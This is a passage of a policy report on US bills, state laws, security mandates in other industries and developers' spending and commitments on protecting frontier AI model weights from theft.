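| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on weights | Publish how the company secures nonpublic weights, and comply | None reported by Hashim and colleagues | None reported by Hashim and colleagues |
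| Who sets the standard | The developer, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary | The government | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who inspects | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Main sanction | Up to $1 million per violation per day; court orders | Blocked release; liability to third parties | No approval to release |
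| Status | Introduced in July, revised in November | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate |

SAFE and MONITOR might improve security even without a clause on model weights. An official who can refuse approval can ask for better access controls first, and on-site evaluators may notice problems such as a widely shared password. But evaluators hired to test a model's behavior may lack the skill or authority to inspect a server room. A release decision also comes late, since weights can be stolen before release. SAFE would apply earlier than MONITOR because it would also require tests before internal use.

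SAFE's liability clause would probably do little about theft. It makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A criminal who uses a stolen model to attack a hospital intends the attack, so the hospital would have trouble using this clause against the developer that failed to guard the weights.

### Who would do the inspecting

The effect of a security rule depends on whether the agency responsible has enough staff to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about proposals for a check before release, which would be effective only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier model. The institute also questioned the plan to build a market of private assessors from nothing, suggesting that government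 assessors could be faster and more independent with only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

The FRONTIER Act gives its new office many duties and few resources. The blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line among the definitions. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write rules for frameworks, rules for verifiers and criteria for judging changes to models, and set up two confidential reporting systems. Developers' fees would cover only the registration scheme, whereas in New York they will fund the whole office. Trahan's summary mentions no source of money for the rest of the work.

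Security inspectors would be especially hard to find. Most people who can judge whether a network would withstand a foreign intelligence service have worked for an intelligence agency. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring these people, so the government would be competing for inspectors with the companies it wanted to inspect.

Supporters of private verification see it as a way round this shortage. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted in a statement on Capitol Releases, argued for competing verifiers who are accountable for results, saying that writing perfect rules and then leaving them unchanged won't work. But if developers choose and pay the verifier, the most lenient one may win the most business. The threat of losing a licence would counter that only if the Under Secretary had enough staff to notice a lenient verifier.

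Under the July text, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its licence, and the licensing rules could themselves take six months. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed either bill in the spring of 2027, the main checks might not begin until late 2028.

### Preemption and the patchwork

Companies that operate nationally have long wanted a federal law that preempts state AI laws, so that they can follow one set of rules. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork. The administration and many Republicans in Congress have also pressed for preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI rules from a budget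 bill, but the idea soon came back. CSIS observed in 2026 that the federal government had actively opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI.

The June draft offered a compromise in which Congress would regulate frontier developers itself and override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the preemption clause targeted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

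The draft bill drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but not its preemption, according to a report on ArcaMax, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that preemption made it worse than nothing.

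In July the sponsors narrowed the clause to a ban on states imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause would have overridden laws already in force.

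The narrower clause might not have blocked a strict state security law, because a duty to keep weights reasonably secure is not a duty to publish, hire an auditor or report an incident. A company would certainly have argued that the ban covered such a law anyway, but as worded, the clause could have cost a state its disclosure rules while leaving it the power to set a minimum security standard.

For campaigners who cared only about theft, the July bill was therefore a better trade-off than its critics acknowledged. It threatened three state laws that set no minimum level of security, but provided for reports of every theft, an unredacted security plan for a federal official, and fines that increase daily. Most of the groups involved also care about other risks, however, and they had little reason to trust an office with no budget.

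None of the three December proposals overrides a stronger state law. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The November election is one likely cause, since Trahan outlined the revised bill just over two weeks later and without Obernolte. Pressure had already been building in September, when a coalition including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate a letter asking Congress to set a floor and let states go beyond it. The Washington group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

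The patchwork argument has also been weak so far, because one framework can satisfy all three state laws on model weights. Companies will have a valid complaint if several states write different mandatory standards, which may happen. On 18 November a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving California the power to issue emergency shutdown orders and to cap AI self-improvement. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the proposal with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

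Espionage is a better argument for a federal standard, because federal agencies know far more about it than the states do. But it doesn't justify forbidding California from setting stricter requirements.

### What the campaigners and companies want

The September letter called for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. It said that nobody outside the companies knows whether they follow "even their own commitments to security and safety". But it did not mention model weights or theft, and its examples were mostly about models escaping control. A law could meet every demand in the letter without requiring developers to secure their servers. This is the clearest sign in Washington that funding general AI safety advocacy may produce rather little advocacy for security.

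*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to proposing a security standard. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels within six months and set the safeguards required at each, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control for laboratories that handle germs. Examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. RAND's scale ranks levels of protection but doesn't specify how much a particular model needs, which a hazard scale could do. The hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the agencies that wrote them would determine whether they dealt properly with theft.

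Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would override some state laws, and companies could pay the evaluators who examined them. A spokesperson said the draft set out proposals the company had advocated since June. If the draft follows the federal proposal that CSIS examined, it contains no security measures. Hashim (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suggested that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

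In early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own call for standards that keep people in control of AI. Brockman is also among the largest donors to the network campaigning for light regulation, so it is hard to know how strict a standard he wants.

### After the November elections

Congress made little progress on AI legislation before the elections. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the weeks after the elections to force through their own bill.

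Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes. As the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell is the person most likely to lead it. She has already published six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

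Despite their large majorities, Democrats cannot legislate alone. If the Senate keeps its filibuster, most bills will need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Democrats may not be united either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party, which won with many different kinds of candidate, to split under pressure to produce results. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

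The present bills will also lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Campaigners can then ask for an explicit duty to protect weights, while the drafting is unsettled and both parties are angry about Chinese spying in the chip industry. The companies will have an opening too, because any bill will need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature, and preemption is the most obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return.

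## What security mandates achieved in other industries

Congress could draw on other industries' security rules in writing a duty for AI developers. Nuclear plants, power companies, hospitals and shops that take payment cards all work under such rules, as chemical plants did until 2023. Their experience is fairly good evidence about what makes companies follow the rules, but much weaker evidence about how many break-ins the rules prevent.

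### Why companies underinvest

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published the standard model of security spending in 2002. A company spends an amount z on security. The chance of a breach, S(z), falls as z rises, and a breach costs the company L. The company chooses the z that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

z + S(z) × L

It should keep spending until one more dollar of security prevents only one more dollar of expected loss.

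A hypothetical developer that spends z on security has a chance S(z) = 0.1 / (1 + z/$10 million) of losing its model weights in a year. With no spending, the chance is 10%. The first $10 million halves it to 5%, but the next $10 million only lowers it to 3.3%.

If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the developer minimizes its total cost when (1 + z/$10 million)² = 10, which means spending about $22 million on security. Suppose the theft would do $10 billion of damage to society, including the developer's own loss. If the developer had to bear all of that, the right-hand side would be 100 and the developer would spend $90 million.

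| | Spending that suits the developer | Spending that suits society |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $22 million | $90 million |
| Chance of theft | 3.2% | 1% |
| Developer's expected cost, if it bears $1 billion of the loss | $53 million | $100 million |
| Society's expected cost | $338 million | $190 million |

A security mandate aims to close the $68 million gap in spending. Closing it would benefit society by about $148 million but leave the developer $47 million worse off. On purely financial grounds, the developer would comply only if breaking the rule cost more than that. If the regulator caught one violator in five, the fine would have to be about $235 million, far above the maximum for a single violation under any of the state AI laws.

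*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. It warned that companies can rationally invest less in cybersecurity than society needs because some of the losses fall on others.

Gordon and Loeb also showed that, in their model, for two broad families of breach curve, the most a sensible company should spend is about 37% of the loss it would expect with no security. The invented developer would expect to lose $100 million a year without security, so its $22 million is well within the limit. Low spending is therefore not in itself evidence of negligence.

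Nobody knows how much protection a frontier developer gains at each level of security spending, and the relationship may not be smooth. If a foreign intelligence service can defeat everything short of isolated networks and special hardware, the first $90 million might do almost nothing to stop it. A mandate that raised spending from $22 million to $90 million would then help against criminals but do little against states.

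The model also leaves out the thief's choice of target. In some economic models, companies facing targeted attacks overinvest in security because each gains by diverting the thief to another company. A developer might therefore spend heavily to be safer than its rivals while the industry remained easy to steal from.

### Security rules in seven industries

In a 2025 RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules in seven industries. Defence contractors have two sets, one for classified information and one for sensitive but unclassified information.

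| Industry | Who runs the rules | How the rules define enough security |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safeguards that a plant must have to keep its licence |
| Chemical plants (until 2023) | Department of Homeland Security | 18 results to achieve, by methods each plant chose |
| Electric grid | An industry body with federal backing | Ten standards for critical infrastructure |
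| Defence contractors, classified work | Defence Department security agency | Detailed procedures |
| Defence contractors, unclassified work | Defence Department | Cybersecurity controls written into contracts |
| Cloud services for government | General Services Administration | Three tiers, depending on the harm a breach could do |
| Health care | Department of Health and Human Services | Some fixed rules, plus each provider's own risk assessment |
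| Payment cards | An industry council | 12 detailed requirements |

The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Some federal officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration had just taken office, and few interviewees worked at AI companies. The interviews mainly covered what help AI developers needed, so the evidence on older industries comes largely from documents, including reports by government auditors.

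Mitch and colleagues concluded that a successful regime needs four things: an institution with the legal authority, staff and expertise to run it; requirements clear enough to judge a company by; someone to verify compliance; and consequences for companies that fail to comply. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied fully.

This finding is about compliance, though. Public data on companies' security were too limited to support firm conclusions about which regimes produced the best protection. A regime might get every company to follow its rules and still stop few attacks, and the researchers would have had little way to tell.

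### Voluntary standards on the electric grid

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. The industry then set up a body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, to write voluntary standards. Power companies depend on one another when demand is high, so one utility's neglect can cut off its neighbours' supply.

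Some companies never fully followed the standards, and the industry body had no legal power to enforce them. In 2003 the grid had its largest blackout. The industry body itself asked Congress for help, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave the body the power to enforce standards and penalise violators.

The rules became binding only after forty years and a second disaster. The case supports campaigners who doubt that AI developers' voluntary policies will last, and it shows that an industry may welcome mandatory rules if its members suffer from one another's carelessness. But there is better evidence for the change in the law than for how much companies changed their behaviour afterwards.

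Letting the industry write the rules also left gaps in them. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the best practices set out by a leading standards organisation.

### Too few inspectors

In health care, the federal rules on patient data carry penalties, but too few people enforce them. The rules cover more than a million providers, insurers and related businesses. Between 2010 and 2023 the enforcing office's investigative staff shrank by 30%, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. At one point it had 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations.

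In the early years the office relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The department's inspector general concluded in 2024 that the audits were still too narrow to show whether organisations were protecting those records.

The Pentagon had a similar experience with companies that had much more to lose because they depended on government contracts. It let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. Auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found that the contractors had not consistently followed those rules. Some lacked multifactor login, and others handled software flaws or sensitive information poorly. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they can win work.

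Outside checks can fail too. Payment card companies require many merchants to have their systems scanned for weaknesses, but when independent researchers tested the scanning tools, some did not consistently detect known flaws. As a result, merchants with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Illinois's yearly audit of AI developers could fail in the same way if the auditors know little about computer security.

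A slow regulator can also lead organisations to bypass a mandate. Cloud companies need federal authorisation before agencies may use their services, but the office in charge could not keep up with applications, so some agencies used unauthorised services instead of waiting.

### Chemical plants and nuclear power

More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility, and the federal rules for these sites were among the more thoughtful that RAND studied. They applied only to plants that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. Each plant assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan, and inspectors judged whether the plan would achieve the 18 required results. For example, a laboratory on an open university campus could control access to one building instead of fencing the campus.

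In 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer found it relevant.

The law expired in 2023, and the department lost its power to enforce the rules. Plants could keep their fences and cameras, but inspectors could no longer make them maintain either. The law had also required plants to screen staff and visitors against a terrorism watchlist, and this screening had identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. An expiry date may help a bill to pass, but all later enforcement then depends on a busy Congress renewing the law.

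Nuclear operators face the strongest incentive to comply, because they can't run a plant without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke that licence, publishes its enforcement actions and sends more inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered plants to strengthen their defences, and operators had to pay for guards and barriers. At least some of this spending very probably wouldn't have happened without the order, because the Commission would have had no need to order measures that operators were going to take anyway. It is almost impossible to test whether the spending prevented an attack, because attacks on nuclear plants are so rare.

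### What the statistics show

The statistical evidence on data breaches is much better. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Because states acted in different years, researchers can compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not. These laws are closer to a disclosure duty like California's SB 53 than to a minimum standard, because they do not require any particular level of security.

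An early study that took this approach, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), estimated from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by about 6.1%.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effects of individual clauses in these state laws. It compared states that adopted each clause with a weighted average of other states where identity theft reports had previously followed a similar trend. A basic duty to notify customers, or a right for them to sue, reduced identity theft reports by about 3–5%. A duty to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%, as did applying the law to encrypted data. But reports rose by about 5% in states that made companies disclose even breaches they judged to be low-risk.

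Identity theft can fall without security improving, because people who learn of a breach can cancel a card or freeze their credit. Kesari found the largest effects from clauses that help consumers limit the damage. Nobody can disable a stolen AI model in the same way. The result for regulators may apply better to AI, since an official who hears of a theft can investigate the company and warn others. That strengthens the case for making developers report every theft of model weights to the government.

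Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found that breaches did not decrease in number or size after states passed these laws, and that misuse of the breached data did not later decrease either. The estimates were precise, so the null result was probably not just due to too little data. However, other researchers who also compared states that adopted the laws at different times found a significant fall in breaches. The effect is hard to measure partly because a reporting law can reveal breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the extra reports may mask a real improvement.

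Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that companies became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment after their states passed disclosure laws. The return that shareholders demanded also fell, which suggests they saw these companies as less risky. But *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies responded to the same laws by holding more cash. Some seem to have been preparing to pay for a breach as well as, or instead of, trying to prevent one.

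Disclosure laws are supposed to work by making companies afraid of losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this using the 2014 breach of Home Depot, the largest US home improvement chain. Thieves entered its network with a supplier's stolen login and took 56 million card numbers over several months. The company apparently didn't know until a journalist reported it.

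The data covered 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 stores, beginning about nine weeks before the news broke. At 188 of the stores, angry customers could easily switch to the chain's main competitor, Lowe's, because it had a store within three miles. If customers were punishing Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at those stores than at the other 114, but the estimated difference was about zero.

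The sales figures varied so much that the study can't rule out a loss of perhaps as much as a sixth of sales at the stores near a Lowe's. Its estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any drop in customers that was equal across all Home Depot stores. Even so, customers seem to have reacted very little to what was then the largest retail breach.

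An AI developer probably has even less to fear from its customers. Home Depot's customers had their card numbers stolen, but someone who uses a chatbot to write letters loses nothing obvious when a foreign state copies the model. A law that relies on public disclosure to protect weights therefore needs pressure from someone else, such as investors, government customers or a regulator.

### When compliance replaces security

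A common objection to mandates is that companies focus on passing inspections and neglect actual threats. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat them as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they complete the list. Companies also have a limited number of security engineers, and collecting evidence for auditors leaves them less time to look for intruders.

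For example, a merchant could pass the payment card scan with serious flaws still in its systems. Buying more security products doesn't guarantee better security either. Hydari and colleagues describe earlier research in which security investment reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones. The suggested explanation is that skilled hackers take the investment as a sign that a company has something worth stealing. This odd result isn't a reason to stop buying security, but it could apply to frontier developers, which are among the most digitalised companies.

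The health care and defence audits are evidence against the concern that mandates make organisations obsess over a checklist, since many of those audited had failed to complete it. Requiring a hospital or contractor to adopt multifactor login improves security even if the manager does it only to satisfy an inspector. A manager who handled classified work told the RAND team that detailed rules were easier to understand and follow because they left less room for argument.

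The objection is therefore weak against basic controls but much stronger against checklists meant to stop the most capable attackers, because an intelligence service will look for whatever the list leaves out. Rules that specify a result, such as stopping a certain class of attacker, give engineers more freedom to respond, but an inspector then has to judge whether the defences are good enough. Smaller health care providers struggled even to write the risk assessments that flexible rules require.

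A realistic break-in test avoids some of these problems, because a company can't pass it with paperwork. The US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent about eight months attacking a federal agency's network as a foreign state might. Private testers typically take two or three months and lack secret intelligence about how states operate. But government testers are scarce, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025.

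### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to design four approaches to frontier AI security, which they rated as follows.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
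| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Under the first approach, Congress would give a Commerce Department institute power over all developers of high-risk models. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need a plan to stop nation-state attackers. Officials would inspect its premises, and government hackers would test its defenses by trying to break in.

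Companies would get time to fix what the inspectors found, perhaps 30 days for a critical failure. After that, RAND's illustrative fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. A developer that was 45 days past the deadline would owe $235 million, roughly the amount in the invented example. But RAND also suggests capping fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%, so only a company with revenue of at least nearly $12 billion could owe that much. The institute could also halt the training of new models, which might worry a developer more than a fine would.

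The second approach would extend the existing authorisation scheme for cloud services to AI developers. The White House could start it without a new law, but a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government. RAND suggests that models used with secret data should meet SL5, which it judged out of reach in 2024, so the top tier might at first have no eligible suppliers.

An industry consortium would run the third scheme. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept audits and could lose their certificates. Companies know which controls work and might follow rules more willingly if they had helped write them, but they would also have a reason to keep the rules easy. The electric grid went a long time without enforceable standards, which counts against this approach.

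Under the fourth approach, the government would share intelligence, test developers' defences and help vet staff, and NIST, the federal standards agency, would work with companies on technical standards. This approach would create no general duty. Much of it would be useful under the other approaches too.

RAND's ratings are reasoned judgements. RAND had no data for ranking the older regimes by the security they achieved, so it could not have calculated how much a new one would provide. The order is plausible, but the "high" rating for government standards depends on Congress funding a capable institute, which the health care case gives reason to doubt.

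Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds of questions in early 2025. The experts expressed only limited optimism about these measures. They were considering a wide range of catastrophes, so their doubts were not specifically about security rules.

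### How far the comparison holds

In one respect, AI should be much easier to supervise than the older industries. A regulator might have fewer than ten large developers to inspect, compared with more than a million health care organisations. A team of 60 would be tiny for health care, but it could spend months with each AI company. Frontier developers can also afford specialists that a country doctor or a small defence supplier can't, so the usual complaint that security rules overburden small businesses is weaker here, provided the threshold for coverage stays high.

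But a handful of very rich companies can resist a regulator more effectively than thousands of small ones. They can hire its best staff, dispute every order and tell Congress that strict rules will help China. The regulator might also hesitate to suspend a company that the government relies on.

The speed of AI development makes fixed lists riskier than they were for chemical plants. Guidance that goes unrevised for ten years would be useless to a developer that rebuilds its computing systems every year or two. New York's banking regulator has shown that a cybersecurity rule can be updated, but an AI regulator would have to update its rules more often and would need engineers who understood the new systems.

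Classified defence work is the closest precedent for defending against foreign states. Its contractors follow detailed rules, and their staff need security clearances. But the government owns the secrets and decides who may see them, and contractors can include the cost of protecting them in their prices. AI developers, by contrast, own their models and sell mainly to private customers. They also employ many foreign researchers, and full clearances are limited to US citizens, so a developer that copied the defence rules could lose some of its best people.

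Theft of weights is also harder to notice than most of the failures these regimes were meant to prevent. A blackout is obvious, and stolen card numbers eventually turn up in fraud. A spy agency that copies a model has good reason to keep the theft secret, and there may be no victim to complain. So an AI regulator could go years without knowing whether its rules were working, and break-in tests might be its only regular measure of success.

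Organisations under the older regimes also had cheap improvements left to make, such as adding the basic safeguards that auditors found missing at hospitals and contractors. The leading AI developers already have most of those safeguards, and RAND's cases include no example of a general mandate making commercial companies build and pay for the far costlier defences of SL4 and above.

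## Whether developers spend more on security because of the law

Developers probably spend a little more on security because of the new laws, but there is no sign yet of a large increase. The American state laws require little that the leading companies had not already promised, and the fines are far smaller than the cost of good protection. The EU's fines are large enough to matter, but the Commission gained the power to impose them only in August 2026. Developers also have strong reasons to spend on security apart from these laws. Anthropic, for example, postponed training its next model so it could improve security, though no American statute required it to.

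### What the companies spend

The simplest test would be to compare each developer's security budget before and after the laws. But outsiders mostly have to work from hints, such as OpenAI's hiring of former spies and Meta's restricted building, which aren't enough to calculate a yearly security budget for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

There is better evidence about Anthropic, which published a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company told investors it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a new model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the weights. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive,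 Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks on 30 November. The two statements may describe the same delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) lists two aims for the delay: the security of model weights and alignment, which means making the model behave as people intend.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but the other accounts describe a delay in training. Postponing training gives engineers time to secure the servers before there is anything on them to steal, while postponing a release mainly prevents misuse by customers. The two kinds of delay are easy to confuse because Anthropic had also held back some releases until it could improve the filters that detect misuse.

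The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). If each employee costs $1 million a year (an invented figure), their work costs more than $100 million a year. But if only 20 of them protect model weights, only $20 million of that goes toward preventing theft.

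The delay may have cost more than the staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the delay eventually costs the company only 0.5% of one such quarter's revenue, it loses $84 million in sales. That may be the largest cost, but a security budget would not include it. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a shortage of cash, which is much less scarce than time and convenience, can't explain any weakness in its security.

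The cost of the higher security levels is harder to estimate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set out a standard for data centres that could plausibly stop the most capable states. It describes the kind of standard developers need as "productivity-optimised", which suggests that lost productivity would be a large part of the burden. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and support shared across these areas, so developers presumably cannot simply buy this protection.

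According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of infrastructure spending. If stronger security added 0.1% to that, it would cost about $900 million. Nobody has shown that 0.1% is the right figure, but even a small percentage of these commitments is far more than the fines in the American state laws.

It is also uncertain what the companies have achieved with their spending. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that the companies don't publish their levels. The estimate is roughly consistent with the later assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3.

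### Promises before and after the laws

Developers' published promises are easier to compare than their budgets. METR checked twelve companies' safety policies for nine elements and quoted the passages where it found them. Every policy except that of the South Korean company Naver covered the security of model weights. METR found that developers generally promise to stop more sophisticated attackers as their models become more dangerous.

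This survey is good evidence about which subjects the policies cover, but much weaker evidence about how strong the promises are. A detailed plan to resist foreign states and a vague promise of suitable controls would each count as a policy that covers weight security. For example, the passage METR quotes from OpenAI's framework calls for "appropriate security controls" while the company is developing a highly capable system.

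The policies' dates are some evidence of what caused them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the versions that five leading developers had in force in late 2025, and all five date from before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

| Developer | Policy in force when SB 53 became law | Promise to halt development if safeguards fall short | Signed the EU Code's security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
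| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Yes, until February 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Yes | No |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No, only release | Yes |

SB 53 therefore did not create these policies. A more direct cause was a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. But politicians were already debating SB 1047, and the EU had just adopted its AI Act, so some companies may have hoped that a voluntary promise would make strict rules seem unnecessary.

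The EU Code probably changed developers' security promises more than SB 53 did. Four of the five developers signed it, agreeing to defend against the kind of attackers SL3 is meant to stop. Meta did not sign, which makes it a possible comparison case. If the Code had a large effect, the signatories should have strengthened their security more than Meta did after August 2025. But with only one non-signatory, any difference could easily have another explanation.

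### How Anthropic weakened a promise

Anthropic's policy is the best test of whether a law stops a company from weakening its security commitments. On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped an important promise about future security.

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied stronger models to stronger protection, including security against state hackers at about RAND's SL4. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that SL4 is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed the language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in remarks relayed by Semafor, that one reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

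The retreat was smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. The old promise about SL4 had also let the company lower its protection if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit the constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

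They also describe an unwelcome side effect of the old policy. Declaring that a model had passed a capability threshold would require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A law that makes companies follow their own plans could strengthen that reason, because a company that failed to provide the safeguards would risk a fine as well as embarrassment.

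Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its 8 July version, contains both the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at that stage. If AI becomes able to automate the work of top research teams, the company also plans ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and comprehensive logs of its own AI development. Anthropic had published five versions of the policy in less than five months, which shows how easily a company can revise a voluntary promise.

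SB 53, which lets developers rewrite their frameworks, did little to prevent any of this. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and explains in its scaling policy that it handles laws such as SB 53 this way. This is a sensible way to deal with legal definitions that differ from the company's own, but it could leave the more ambitious promises in a voluntary document and those that are safer for the company to make in the document that the Attorney General can enforce.

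The separation still leaves a developer with some legal risk, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also applies to voluntary policies. But dropping a plan to build stronger controls later is different from lying about current controls.

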